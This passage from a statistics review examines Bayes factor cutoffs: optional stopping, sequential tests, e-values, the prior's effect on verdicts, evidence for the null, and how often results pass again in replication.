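One opportunity to reach the cutoff arises when neither model is true. If the coin in their example is actually fair, the difference between heads and tails drifts randomly and eventually reaches any value. Two researchers with opposite theories, each allowed up to 100,000 flips, are then both nearly certain to get a Bayes factor of 10 for their own theory. Even when they may stop only between the 20th and 200th flip, each gets a Bayes factor of 100 more than half the time. Sanborn and Hills found the same pattern in a more realistic comparison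 of two theories of forgetting, one in which memory fades along an exponential curve and one in which it fades along a power curve. When the simulated truth was midway between the curves, a researcher could get a Bayes factor of 100 for either theory in more than half of the experiments. A Bayesian can fairly reply that the comparison was useless because neither model was any good. But researchers in psychology rarely know that their models are that bad, and they can't learn it from the Bayes factor.

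Collecting data until the cutoff is reached can also produce a verdict for the null when the effect is real but small. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations and a researcher who uses the standard normal prior hopes to show that there is none. With 20 participants, the Bayes factor is below 1/3 in 49 percent of studies, and each further look gives the researcher another chance. The limit of one third on false verdicts for the null does not apply here, because it holds only on average over effects drawn from the prior. The standard normal prior puts 16 percent of its weight on effects between −0.2 and 0.2, so this average is a poor guide to a field where most effects are that small.

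de Heide and Grünwald turned this into a criticism of Rouder's check. They simulated the t-test with a default Cauchy prior, but kept the real effect at 0.3 standard deviations instead of drawing it from the prior. With a fixed sample, the odds that the test gave were only slightly wrong. When the simulated researcher could stop at odds of 10 to 1, the error was much larger, and experiments that stopped early overstated the evidence on average.

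A calculation with the standard normal prior shows where the overstatement comes from. If real effects are always 0.3, experiments that stop with a Bayes factor of exactly 10 after 10 participants include only 4.5 times as many real effects as true nulls. For experiments that stop at the same Bayes factor after 25 participants, the ratio is 11.8. The prior gives substantial probability to large effects, which would explain an impressive result from 10 people. But an effect of 0.3 rarely produces such a result without luck, and luck can also produce it when there is no effect.

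Rouder replies to this kind of argument that his critics judge Bayesian statistics "as if they were frequentist statistics". de Heide and Grünwald answer that drawing effects from the prior makes sense only if the researcher believes the prior, and that few users of default priors do. They test this belief with a standard prior for a coin's chance of heads, which makes values within .01 of 0 or 1 ten times as probable as values between .49 and .51. Anyone who believed this should accept a bet that pays 11 cents if the chance is in the first range and costs a dollar if it is in the second. They offered the bet to several Bayesians who use the prior, and most refused.

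Some default priors change as the data come in. The usual prior for regression, for example, depends on the design of the experiment. De Heide and Grünwald imagine a researcher who plans to test fertilizer doses on 40 pots of wheat and checks the results after 23. The prior for 23 pots differs from the prior for 40, and it is unclear which one the researcher should use to decide whether to stop.

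Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, observe that authors mean different things when they say that Bayesian methods handle optional stopping. Rouder asks how far a given set of data should move someone who believes both models are worth comparing and accepts the prior. For that person, the reason for stopping is irrelevant. Sanborn and Hills ask how often a determined researcher can get a convincing Bayes factor for a false model, which depends on the stopping rule. De Heide and Grünwald ask whether a Bayes factor of 10 still means odds of 10 to 1 when real effects differ from the prior, and they show that stopping early makes the mismatch worse.

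Sanborn and Hills's question matters to anyone who adopts a cutoff as a policy, such as a journal editor. Rouder's answer still applies to a reader of a single paper who knows the prior and finds it plausible. Sanborn and Hills suggest that reviewers ask for Bayes factors under several priors, and that researchers choose the stopping rule carefully in advance.

### Using the cutoff openly as a stopping rule

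A researcher can also announce the cutoff beforehand and collect data until the Bayes factor reaches it. In *Sequential hypothesis testing with Bayes factors*, Schönbrodt, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2017) studied this procedure for comparing two groups and found that it typically needs samples 50 to 70 percent smaller than the best significance test with a fixed sample, while leading to wrong conclusions no more often. The reduction comes from studies in which the Bayes factor reaches the cutoff early.

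One of Schönbrodt and colleagues' rules is to collect at least 20 observations and then stop when the Bayes factor is above 7 or below 1/7. If the true effect is 0.3 or more, this rule wrongly accepts the null in fewer than 4 percent of studies. The cutoff of 7 comes from their table of simulated error rates, so a researcher who uses it this way is choosing it for its error rates. De Heide and Grünwald, who criticize Rouder's claim, do not object to this use.

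Abraham Wald developed a similar method in the 1940s. His sequential test compares two exact hypotheses and sets the cutoffs from the error rates that the researcher will accept. For a false positive rate of .05 and a power of .80, the cutoffs are about 16 (.80/.05) and 0.21 (.20/.95). Bayesian Spectacles' *Same same but different*, a summary of a paper by Stefan and colleagues, explains that Wald's test and the sequential Bayes factor test use equivalent cutoffs, but users of Wald's test justify them by error rates and users of the Bayes factor test by strength of evidence.

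Planning such a study used to require long simulations. Pawel and Held (2026) replaced them with a direct calculation, which converts the Bayes factor cutoffs into z-values at each check of the data and calculates the chance of crossing them. One of their examples is a two-group design published in 2018, in which the researcher checks the data after every added pair of participants, from 40 to 100 people per group, and stops at a Bayes factor of 30 for an effect or 6 for the null. The calculation took a few seconds and the simulation about 20 minutes, and their results nearly agree.

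| | True effect about 0.5 | No effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for an effect | 70.3% | 0.5% |
| Stops for the null | 1.8% | 71.3% |
| Still undecided at 100 per group | 27.9% | 28.2% |
| Average number per group | 69.4 | 65.7 |

The false positive rate is only 0.5 percent, even after as many as 61 looks. The design saves fewer participants than Schönbrodt and colleagues' figures might suggest. An ordinary test with the same false positive rate and power would need a little over 80 people per group, so the average saving is 15 to 20 percent. It can't be larger because the design requires at least 40 people per group and a very high Bayes factor for an effect. Unlike the ordinary test, though, this design can also end with a decision in favor of the null hypothesis.

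Pawel and Held also reanalyzed a trial of a drug for a rare blood disorder. The investigators had planned looks after 50, 100 and 150 patients, with cutoffs corrected for the repeated looks. At the first look the z-value was 2.23, which would have been significant in a study with one look, but they continued. At the second look it was 2.60, and they stopped because the drug worked. The Bayes factors favoring the effect the investigators had planned for over no effect were 9.2 at the first look and 27.9 at the second. A Bayes factor cutoff of 10 would have led to the same decisions, but a cutoff of 3 would have ended the trial at the first look.

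Stopping early also distorts estimates, even when the conclusion is correct. With the standard normal prior, a Bayes factor of 3 after 20 participants requires an observed effect of at least 0.52 standard deviations. If the true effect is 0.2, every study that stops at 20 participants and concludes there is an effect reports one more than two and a half times the true size. Someone deciding whether a treatment is worth its cost needs a good estimate, and may prefer to keep collecting data after the Bayes factor has passed the cutoff.

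### E-values and safe tests

Some statisticians build tests around the property that makes the 1/k bound work. Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019), in *Safe Testing*, define an e-value as a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 under every version of the null. They compare it to a lottery ticket that costs one dollar and pays out the e-value in dollars. If the null is true, nobody can expect to profit from buying tickets, so a large payout is evidence against the null. A researcher who rejects the null when the e-value reaches 20 has a false positive rate of at most 1/20, or 5 percent.

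A Bayes factor against a fully specified null is an e-value, so a researcher can check the data at any time and keep the false positive rate at or below 5 percent by using a cutoff of 20. A cutoff of 3 guarantees only that the rate is at most about 33 percent. These limits hold for any prior on effect size, but a badly chosen prior makes real effects harder to detect.

E-values also let researchers decide whether to run another study after seeing the results of the last one. Suppose a first trial gives an e-value of 18, which is promising but below 20, so another laboratory runs a second trial. Multiplying the two e-values gives another e-value, because reinvesting the winnings from one fair bet in another is still a fair bet. The second trial needs an e-value of only 1.12 to bring the product above 20. The false positive rate stays below 5 percent even if nobody can say when the second trial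 would not have been run. An ordinary p-value lacks this guarantee because its calculation depends on what the researchers would have done if the first results had been different.

The drawback is lower power at a fixed sample size. With 100 participants and the standard normal prior, a Bayes factor of 20 requires a z-value of 3.27, compared with 1.96 for p < .05. A study of that size would detect an effect of 0.28 standard deviations 32 percent of the time instead of 80 percent. Grünwald and colleagues reduce this loss by choosing a prior that puts all its weight on two effects of equal size in opposite directions, which lowers the required z-value to about 2.72 and raises the power to 53 percent. They acknowledge that some statisticians would hardly call this prior Bayesian, since it depends on the planned number of participants. In their preliminary experiments with the t-test, being able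 to stop early made up for the remaining loss of power, and researchers needed about as much data as with the standard test.

*A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"* (2024) praises the way e-values handle further data collection, but objects that in a series of tests, only the first e-value is a coherent Bayes factor, and that the product of the e-values doesn't behave like a product of Bayes factors. This is true if the second laboratory chooses its own prior. But Grünwald and colleagues show that if it uses the first trial's posterior for the effect as its prior, and the null is fully specified, the product is exactly the Bayes factor for all the data together. When the null isn't fully specified, as in the voting example, e-values still exist, but researchers can't always check the results whenever they like. They may have to finish each planned batch before deciding whether to collect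 another.

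## Dependence on the prior and verdicts for the null

The 1/k bound on false positives holds for any prior on effect size, but whether a particular result passes the cutoff depends on the prior the researcher chose. The prior also largely determines how much data is needed to reach a verdict for the null.

### The same data under four priors

Suppose 100 people each provide one score, and the average is 0.28 standard deviations above zero. The z-value is 2.8 and the p-value is .005. The alternative is a normal prior centered on zero, but its standard deviation, τ, can now differ from 1. The formula for the Bayes factor becomes

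BF10 = (1 + nτ²)^(−1/2) × exp[(z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²)].

| Standard deviation of the prior | Prior weight on effects from 0.08 to 0.48 | BF10 | Verdict with a cutoff of 3 | Verdict with a cutoff of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 33% | 10.6 | effect | effect |
| 1 | 15% | 4.8 | effect | undecided |
| 3.2 | 5% | 1.6 | undecided | undecided |
| 10 | 1.6% | 0.5 | undecided | undecided |

The second column shows why the Bayes factor changes. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.08 to 0.48, and the Bayes factor is nearly proportional to the weight that the prior gives to this range. Very narrow priors lower the Bayes factor too, to 2.0 at a standard deviation of 0.05, because they make the alternative almost the same as the null. A result of this size passes a cutoff of 3 if the prior's standard deviation is between 0.07 and 1.65, and a cutoff of 10 if it is between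 0.19 and 0.38.

The prior affects estimates much less than it affects Bayes factors. If the effect exists, the best estimate of its size is 0.26 with the narrowest prior in the table and 0.28 with the other three. More data make the estimates agree even more closely, but in a large sample a prior ten times as wide still gives a Bayes factor about one tenth as large. This difference matters when the result is near a cutoff or the data favor the null, but hardly matters when the effect is obvious, because the Bayes factor is enormous with either prior.

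*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, compared seven variants of the conversation with a baseline. For six of them, the Bayes factors favored no difference. When the researchers doubled the prior's standard deviation from 10 to 20, and again to 40, one variant's BF01 rose from 4.56 to 9.11 and then to 17.70. They conclude that the pattern does not depend on the width of the prior, because all six Bayes factors favor the null at every width. The direction of the evidence does stay the same, but two of the six have a BF01 below 3 with the narrowest prior and above 4 with the prior used in the main analysis, so a researcher with a cutoff of 3 would reach different verdicts under the two priors.

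### The reversal paradox

Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, proved that changing the width of the prior can always reverse the direction of the evidence from a significant result. The proof covers the model used above, in which the scores are normal with a known standard deviation and the prior is normal and centered on zero. Let k be nτ². At k = 0 the alternative is identical to the null, so the Bayes factor is 1. If the z-value is above 1 or below −1, widening the prior first raises BF10, which peaks at k = z² − 1, and then lowers it toward zero. BF10 therefore falls through 1 at exactly one point, k*, which satisfies

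(1 + k*) ln(1 + k*) = z²k*.

Lovric's "flip point" is the prior width below which the Bayes factor favors an effect and above which it favors the null. Every result with p < .05 has an absolute z-value of at least 1.96, so it has a flip point.

In one of Lovric's examples, 50 observations give a z-value of 2.0, and the Bayes factor switches from favoring the alternative to favoring the null when the prior standard deviation exceeds 0.99. A researcher who chooses a standard deviation of 0.8 gets a BF10 of 1.2, and one who chooses 1.5 gets 0.68. The default Cauchy prior, with a scale of 0.707, gives a BF10 of almost exactly 1 for these data.

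The proof shows that such priors exist, but not that anyone would choose them. With 100 observations, the flip point is 0.64 for a z-value of 1.96, 2.26 for 2.5 and 9.00 for 3.0. At a z-value of 3.0, only a researcher who expected effects of about nine standard deviations would find that the data favored the null. The reversal also has to be large to change a verdict under the three-way rule, since Bayes factors of 1.2 and 0.68, for example, both count as undecided. If the p-value is above .029, no normal prior centered on zero gives a Bayes factor above 3, so these priors can't produce opposite verdicts. In the example with a z-value of 2.8, a verdict for the null would require a prior standard deviation of about 15.

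In a large study, the width of the prior can change the verdict, as the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox suggests. Lovric considers a trial with 5,000 observations and a z-value of 1.96, where the flip point is a standard deviation of only 0.09. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.707 gives a BF01 of 7.3, and a standard deviation of 2 gives 20.7. With a standard deviation of 0.05, BF01 is 0.62, which slightly favors an effect. Lovric calls this last choice unusually skeptical, but researchers who recruit thousands of people are often looking for a small effect, so it may be the most sensible of the three. If they used the more familiar 0.707 instead, they would decide in favor of the null.

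Lovric contrasts this with p-values, which all users calculate identically even when they disagree about what they mean. That overstates the agreement, because a p-value corrected for repeated looks at the data depends on the researcher's plan. Lovric also describes the two researchers as testing identical hypotheses, but Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* that the prior is part of the hypothesis and that researchers with different priors are asking different questions. "Effects are usually around 0.3" and "effects are usually around 10" are different claims about the world, and the same data can support one and count against the other. This resolves the paradox logically, but it defends only researchers who chose their prior because it expressed their hypothesis.

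### Reporting more than one prior

Bartoš and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, in which the researcher calculates the Bayes factor for a range of priors and checks whether modest changes to the prior would alter the conclusion. Many reporting guidelines also recommend one. For a t-test the calculation is quick, but for a complex model a single fit can take hours or days, and the usual method needs a new fit for every prior.

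Their alternative needs only one additional fit, in which the width of the prior is itself unknown. Suppose that all widths in some range start out equally plausible. After the data, a width has a higher posterior density if the data were more probable under it, so

BF10 at a new prior width equals BF10 at the original width multiplied by the posterior density of the new width divided by the posterior density of the original width.

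In the example with 100 people, the Bayes factor at a width of 1 is 4.8. The posterior density at a width of 0.32 would be 2.2 times that at a width of 1, so the Bayes factor at 0.32 would be 4.8 × 2.2, or 10.6. The researcher does not have to fit the model separately at 0.32.

A sensitivity analysis can show that a verdict doesn't depend on the exact choice of prior. In this example, the verdict for an effect holds across a wide range of reasonable priors with a cutoff of 3, but a moderate change in the prior reverses it with a cutoff of 10. The analysis doesn't settle which priors are reasonable, though, or what to conclude when the Bayes factor passes the cutoff under some of them but not others.

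Datta, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *On Bayes factor functions*, suggest reporting the Bayes factor as a curve over possible effect sizes. They calculate it from ordinary test statistics such as z or t, so readers can also construct it from published results. Their priors peak at a chosen effect size and at the same size in the opposite direction, and give almost no weight to effects near zero. For 100 people and a z-value of 1, BF01 is about 2.7 with peaks at 0.12 standard deviations, about 20 with peaks at 0.32, and about 150 with peaks at 0.50. The data are strong evidence against medium effects but weak evidence about small ones, which a single Bayes factor would not show.

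The curve still depends on the shape of the prior. A Cauchy prior that puts half of its weight between −0.5 and 0.5 gives a BF01 of about 4 for the same data, compared with 150 for the prior with peaks at those two values. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that the method's validity depends on the class of priors. The method also gives no single number to compare with a cutoff, so a researcher who wants a verdict must pick a point on the curve.

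In *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026) keep the cutoff but apply it to two priors. Their rule is for process tracing, a method political scientists use to test explanations of a single case against documents, interviews and other evidence. In their example, a researcher suspects that elites brought an authoritarian leader to power. The rival explanation is that weak institutions failed to stop the leader. The researcher finds nine observations that favor the first explanation and three that favor the second.

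López and colleagues treat the observations as draws from a larger pool of evidence. The researcher's hypothesis is that more than half of the pool favors elites, and the rival hypothesis is that at most half does. If the prior weight for each hypothesis is spread evenly over its range, the Bayes factor in favor of the researcher's hypothesis is 20.67. If all the rival's prior weight is instead on exactly one half, the value most favorable to it, the Bayes factor drops to 2.73. Under the rule, the researcher can set the rival aside when the first Bayes factor is at least 20 and the second is above 1, so this case just passes.

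López and colleagues show that the case is fragile. If the researcher is even 1 percent more likely to find an observation that favors elites than one that favors institutions, the first Bayes factor falls to 20. A correlation of only .02 between observations lowers it to 13.78. If both hypotheses give more weight to an even split of the evidence, it is 7.35. They also applied the rule to six published studies. Five passed, and the sixth passed only when they counted one especially revealing letter as several observations.

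The worst case covers only the rival's prior. If it also covered the prior for the researcher's own hypothesis, the Bayes factor would be close to zero whenever a single observation favored the rival, and almost nothing would pass. The second condition also has no effect in small studies. By their formulas, a result that meets the first condition can fail the second only with roughly 100 observations or more, and the six studies had between 10 and 17. For studies this small, the rule is in effect a cutoff of 20 under one prior. That is stricter than a cutoff of 3, but a different prior can still change the verdict.

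### Errors in the calculation

Researchers who agree on the prior can still get a wrong Bayes factor. In many psychology experiments, the same people respond several times to the same items, and the models for such data are too complex for an exact calculation, so software approximates the Bayes factor, often by bridge sampling.

Schad, Modrák and Vasishth (2024), in *How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?*, tested two widely used software packages on three common designs. They repeatedly picked the null or the alternative at random with known prior probabilities, simulated data from it and had the software calculate the Bayes factor. If the calculation is accurate, the average posterior probability of the alternative should equal its prior probability. It did when the software gave no warning. When the software warned of a numerical problem, the Bayes factors mostly exaggerated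 the evidence for an effect.

Warnings were rare in one design, but appeared in 20 percent of simulations in another and 37 percent in the third. Doubling the number of samples the software drew reduced the 37 percent only to 34.5. Schad, Modrák and Vasishth advise researchers not to trust a Bayes factor with such a warning. They sometimes removed the problem by simplifying or rewriting the model. Their tests covered only a few designs with particular priors, so a Bayes factor without a warning may still be inaccurate.

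### What a verdict for the null adds

Two nonsignificant studies with the same p-value can deserve different verdicts. Suppose both have a z-value of 0.5 and a p-value of .62, but one has 20 people and the other 1,000. With a prior standard deviation of 0.3, the Bayes factor is 0.65 for the small study and 0.12 for the large one. The three-way rule leaves the first undecided and decides for the null in the second. A researcher could also distinguish them with a confidence interval, but would first have to name the smallest effect that matters, which theories seldom specify. Computing the Bayes factor requires only a rough idea of the expected effect size.

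Two reanalyses suggest that researchers need to distinguish evidence for the null from undecided results. *Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about intervention effectiveness in addictions research* covers 55 nonsignificant effects from 12 studies, with priors based on earlier research or expert opinion. Only 11 of the effects had a Bayes factor below 1/3, while 42 were undecided, 26 of which leaned toward an effect. *Bayes factor benefits for clinical psychology*, a review of research on children and adolescents, found that half of the nonsignificant results gave Bayes factors too weak to be worth mentioning. About 44 percent leaned toward an effect, although many of these had missed significance only because researchers had corrected for multiple tests. Under the three-way rule, the original researchers would have had to call most of these results undecided.

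### Default priors and small effects

The advantage disappears if the rule yields a verdict for the null when a small effect exists. Simonsohn (2015), in *The Default Bayesian Test is Prejudiced Against Small Effects*, argues that this often happens with default priors. Simonsohn simulated two-group studies with 50 percent power at p < .05. The default test wrongly supported the null in about 5 percent of studies when the true effect was 0.64 standard deviations, and about five times as often when it was 0.28. The studies of the smaller effect had more participants, so the error was more common in the larger samples. Simonsohn describes the test as a choice between a zero effect and a "biggish" one, with the result favoring zero when the effect is neither.

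Simonsohn discusses a Facebook experiment in which seeing pictures of friends who had voted increased voting by 0.39 percent. The p-value was .02, but the default Bayes factor favored the null by 35 to 1. With a normal prior centered on zero and scaled to tiny effects, the Bayes factor at this p-value can instead favor an effect by up to about 3.9 to 1. The same experiment can therefore pass a cutoff of 3 in either direction, depending on the prior. The default Bayes factor favors the null because its prior puts most of its weight on effects far larger than anyone should expect from a social media message.

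Such a verdict can require little data. If the observed average is exactly zero, BF01 is √(1 + nτ²), which reaches 3 when n = 8/τ². That takes eight people with the standard normal prior, 200 with a prior standard deviation of 0.2, and 800 with 0.1.

Simonsohn showed a draft to three advocates of Bayesian methods. Andrew Gelman agreed completely, but pointed out that a Bayesian can do without Bayes factors. Jeffrey Rouder replied that a fair comparison with p-values must include cases where no effect exists, since researchers don't know in advance which case they are in. His objection to the simulation is reasonable, because a test that seldom supported the null when a small effect existed would also seldom support it when there was none. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers defended Bayesian testing as a welcome alternative to frequentist tests, and suggested that critics develop their own alternative instead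 of complaining about its flaws.

### Inconclusive data as support for the null

Few researchers change the default alternative. Simonsohn (2019), in *Bayes Factors in Ten Recent Psych Science Papers*, looked at the then ten latest empirical articles in *Psychological Science* that mentioned Bayes factors. Most seemed to use them to interpret nonsignificant results as support for the null, and all ten used a default alternative. Simonsohn compares these researchers to members of American retirement savings plans, who can change the default settings but seldom do.

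Simonsohn reanalyzed the first three articles. In one, 16 people pointed at or grasped tilted objects, and the researchers concluded from a BF01 of 4.2 that the direction of the tilt did not affect pointing errors. The confidence interval ran from −0.32 to 0.67 standard deviations, so the data were compatible with a fairly large effect. The data were also 1.3 times as probable under an effect of 0.2 as under no effect. With a normal prior that has a standard deviation of 0.2, BF10 for these data is 0.86, which is inconclusive. In the second article, a study of heart rate after a card game, a BF10 of 0.26 also supported the null, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

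The third article was about whether young children return favors. In one experiment, each child could give a sticker to one of four characters, one of whom had earlier given the child a sticker. The generous character got 28 percent of the stickers, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. The Bayes factor was 0.19, and the confidence interval ruled out a share above 32 percent. Simonsohn accepts that this result may support the null, depending on how much reciprocity a reader finds interesting. The three articles' Bayes factors were nearly the same, although only the third study had enough data to exclude effects of a meaningful size.

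Three articles are too few to show how common the problem is, and surveys of misuse may miss it. In the survey of 167 articles, the team looked for researchers who treated Bayes factors between 1/3 and 3 as proof of no effect. The researchers in Simonsohn's examples followed the rule, since their Bayes factors were all below 1/3. Their mistake was to report a comparison between no effect and fairly large effects as if it covered every effect.

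### Bayes factors only after a nonsignificant test

Some researchers test for an effect with a p-value and calculate a Bayes factor only if the result is nonsignificant. *A cautionary note against selective applications of the Bayes factor* (Schreiner and Kunde, 2024) reports two simulation studies of this strategy. When an effect existed, the strategy severely overestimated the evidence for the null. More informative priors reduced the bias, but Schreiner and Kunde still recommend using one approach for every result.

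To see how the bias can arise, suppose the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations and 1,000 research teams each study 100 people. About 516 teams get p < .05. The other 484 calculate a Bayes factor with the standard normal prior, and about 331 of them declare for the null. None can declare for an effect, because a nonsignificant result from 100 people gives a BF10 of at most 0.67. If all 1,000 teams had calculated Bayes factors, about 268 would have declared for an effect. A reader who sees only the Bayes factors would conclude that most studies support the null and none support an effect.

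The strategy does not change any single study's Bayes factor, and Schad, Modrák and Vasishth note that Bayesian conclusions remain valid when data sets are selected by a rule that depends only on the data. That holds when real effects follow the prior, and here they don't. With a prior standard deviation of 0.2, which suits the true effect, BF01 can't exceed 2.2 in a study of 100 people, so none of the 484 teams would declare for the null. The bias therefore comes partly from a prior suited to larger effects and partly from leaving out the studies that clearly showed the effect.

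### Informed priors and stated alternatives

Bayesians answer most of these objections by recommending informed priors. The addiction reanalysis took its expected effects from earlier studies or experts, then repeated the calculation with a range of values around them. The proportion of undecided results changed little, from 56 to 63 percent. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) more simply treats one eighth of the width of a response scale as a small but meaningful effect and sets the prior's standard deviation accordingly. Either method would have avoided the default test's verdict on the Facebook experiment if the researchers had expected an effect of the right order of magnitude. But researchers need to commit to an informed prior before seeing the data.

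The other reply is that researchers who report support for the null should always say what they compared it with. Simonsohn agrees, and thinks they should write that the data support the null more than the particular alternative they tested. A reader of the Facebook result could then see that the experiment had ruled out large effects but not small ones.

A verdict for the null requires a larger sample when the alternative predicts smaller effects. Some journals require a Bayes factor of 6 for Registered Reports. With the standard normal prior, a researcher can reach that threshold in favor of the null with 35 people if the observed average is exactly zero. With a prior standard deviation of 0.2, the researcher needs at least 875 people.

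## How often a result would pass the cutoff again

Researchers whose result passes a cutoff usually expect that a second study would pass it too. But real effects can fail to pass a second time, and a stricter cutoff makes that more common, so a rule with a smaller share of false findings does not always have a higher repeat rate.

### Fewer false claims without more repeats

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses with 100 participants each. In 100 of the studies, the real effect is 0.3 standard deviations, and in the other 900 it is zero. With the standard normal prior, a Bayes factor above 3 is equivalent to p < .0087 at this sample size. The studies with real effects have an average z-value of 3, so 65 percent of them pass the Bayes factor cutoff and 85 percent pass p < .05. The Bayes factor cutoff therefore yields 65 true positives and 8 false positives, so 11 percent of the results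 that pass are false. The p-value cutoff yields 85 true positives and 45 false positives, so 35 percent are false.

In a second study, a real effect passes again with a probability equal to the power, and a false one with a probability equal to the false positive rate. So

repeat rate = (1 − false share) × power + false share × false positive rate.

The chance that a result passing the Bayes factor cutoff would pass it again is .89 × .65 + .11 × .0087, or 58 percent. For p < .05 it is .65 × .85 + .35 × .05, or 57 percent. The Bayes factor cutoff lets through a smaller share of false results (11 percent of those that pass, against 35 percent), but its results pass again about as often because it has lower power (65 percent against 85 percent).

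| Cutoff | Real effects declared | False effects declared | False share | Repeat rate | Chance of p < .05 in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p < .05 | 85 | 45 | 35% | 57% | 57% |
| BF10 above 3 | 65 | 8 | 11% | 58% | 76% |
| BF10 above 10 | 48 | 2 | 4% | 46% | 82% |

A Bayes factor cutoff of 10 almost eliminates false claims, but fewer than half of the results that pass it would pass it again. The last column shows the replication rate if the new study only has to reach p < .05, whichever cutoff the first one passed. Results that passed the stricter cutoffs then replicate much more often. Anyone comparing replication rates therefore needs to know which cutoff the second study had to pass.

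The repeat rates for a Bayes factor above 3 and p < .05 are nearly tied only because of the sample size. With 50 participants, the repeat rate is 27 percent for a Bayes factor above 3 and 34 percent for p < .05. With 200, the rates are 88 percent and 70 percent. The Bayes factor rule has less power but makes fewer false claims, and the reduction in false claims outweighs the lost power only in larger studies.

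*The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) shows that with a fixed p-value cutoff, adding participants can't push the share of declared effects that are false below a certain minimum. The odds that a declared effect is real equal the prior odds times the power, divided by the false positive rate. Power can't exceed 1, so if one hypothesis in ten is true and the false positive rate stays at .05, at least 31 percent of declared effects are false, however large the studies. A Bayes factor cutoff has no such minimum, because its false positive rate falls as the sample grows. With a cutoff of 3, perfect power, and the same prior odds, the false share would be 7 percent at 100 participants and 2 percent at 1,000.

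Pollanen also warns against confusing the share of significant findings that are real with the share that replicate. If the original studies have a power of .35 and one tested hypothesis in ten is true, 44 percent of significant findings are real, and Pollanen derives a replication rate of about 36 percent. That rate requires the replications to have a power of more than .75. If their power were also .35, the rate would be only 18 percent.

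### Results that only just pass

These repeat rates are averages over all results that pass, including those far beyond the cutoff. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimated the chance that a result with a particular p-value would reach p < .05 in the same direction in a replication of the same size. To do this, they used published studies in three fields to estimate how large true effects are relative to the studies' noise, and corrected for the tendency to publish significant results. Their forecasts of real replications were slightly more accurate than those of prediction markets, in which academics bet on the outcomes.

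| Original p-value | Experimental economics | Psychology | Experimental social science |
|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| .01 | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| .005 | 46% | 44% | 33% |

With the standard normal prior, a Bayes factor of 3 corresponds to p = .01 in a study of about 75 people and to p = .005 in a study of about 285. In these fields, a result that just passes a Bayes factor cutoff of 3 in a study of either size would therefore reach even p < .05 again less than half the time. For a psychology result to have an 80 percent chance of reaching p < .05 again, its original p-value would have to be below .00005, which with 100 participants corresponds to a Bayes factor above about 340.

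Vu and Faridani attribute the low rates to low power, not publication bias. If journals select results by p-value, they treat all results with p = .05 alike, so selection changes how many of these results are published but not how often they repeat. Vu and Faridani add that nudging a p-value from .06 to .049 does little harm, because results with either value have nearly the same chance of repeating. This argument doesn't apply to a researcher who tries many outcome measures, which can move a p-value much further.

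A low repeat rate does not mean that most findings are false. Vu and Faridani call a true effect "near-null" if it is smaller than about a third of the study's standard error. In experimental economics, a finding with p = .05 has a 16 percent chance of being near-null. A successful replication lowers this to 2 percent, and a failed one raises it only to 21 percent, because studies this small often miss real effects. In experimental social science, however, the chance is 76 percent before any replication, so most barely significant results in that field are probably near-null.

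Vu and Faridani accept that a stricter cutoff would raise the average replication rate, but they do not recommend one because it might also discard useful evidence, penalize fields that can't recruit large samples, and encourage researchers to search harder for a passing analysis. All three objections also apply to a stricter Bayes factor cutoff.

### The dance of the Bayes factors

The psychologist Geoff Cumming simulated the same study many times to show how much the p-value varies, which he called the "dance of the p-values." Lakens did the same for Bayes factors, simulating 100,000 studies with 75 people in each of two groups and a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations, and analyzing each with the default test. About a quarter of the Bayes factors were above 3, a quarter were below 1/3, and half were in between.

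Under the three-way rule, two such studies would therefore reach the same verdict only 37.5 percent of the time. In one pair out of eight, the verdict would be an effect in one study and no effect in the other. A Bayes factor above 3 would be followed by another only a quarter of the time, while each study has about a 45 percent chance of p < .05. With a cutoff of 10, about one study in eight would pass in favor of the effect, but none could pass in favor of the null, because with 75 people per group even an observed difference of exactly zero gives a BF01 of only about 5.7.

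In the blog post *no p values are not to blame part 53* (2017), Lakens argues that inconclusive results are to be expected when samples and effects are small, with Bayes factors as much as with p-values. In his view, this variation does harm only when people use a Bayes factor to conclude that an effect does or does not exist. He also objects that researchers who draw such conclusions usually ignore how often they will be wrong, although they could calculate this when planning the study.

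This is a good defense of the Bayes factor as a measure of evidence, but not of the cutoff. Suppose the true effect is 0.2, and two studies of 100 people observe effects of 0.1 and 0.3, both of which are ordinary results. With the standard normal prior, the Bayes factors are 0.16 and 8.6, so the three-way rule gives opposite verdicts. Analyzing all 200 people together gives a Bayes factor of 3.8. The two studies are consistent with each other, but a reader who saw only the verdicts would think they conflicted. To recover the combined result, the reader needs the two estimates as well as the two Bayes factors. Multiplying the Bayes factors gives only 1.4, because the second is calculated without what the first study showed about the size of the effect.

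Schad and colleagues found similar variation in 500 simulated experiments with 15 people each. On average, the Bayes factors favored the correct hypothesis, with a mean posterior probability of 73 percent for the null when there was no effect and 72 percent for the alternative when there was one. But in individual experiments the probability of the alternative ranged from near 0 to near 1 even when the null was true, and many experiments with a real effect favored the null. Bayes factors were much more stable in simulations modeled on a real reading study with 181 people than in those modeled on studies with 30 to 60 people, the more usual size in that field.

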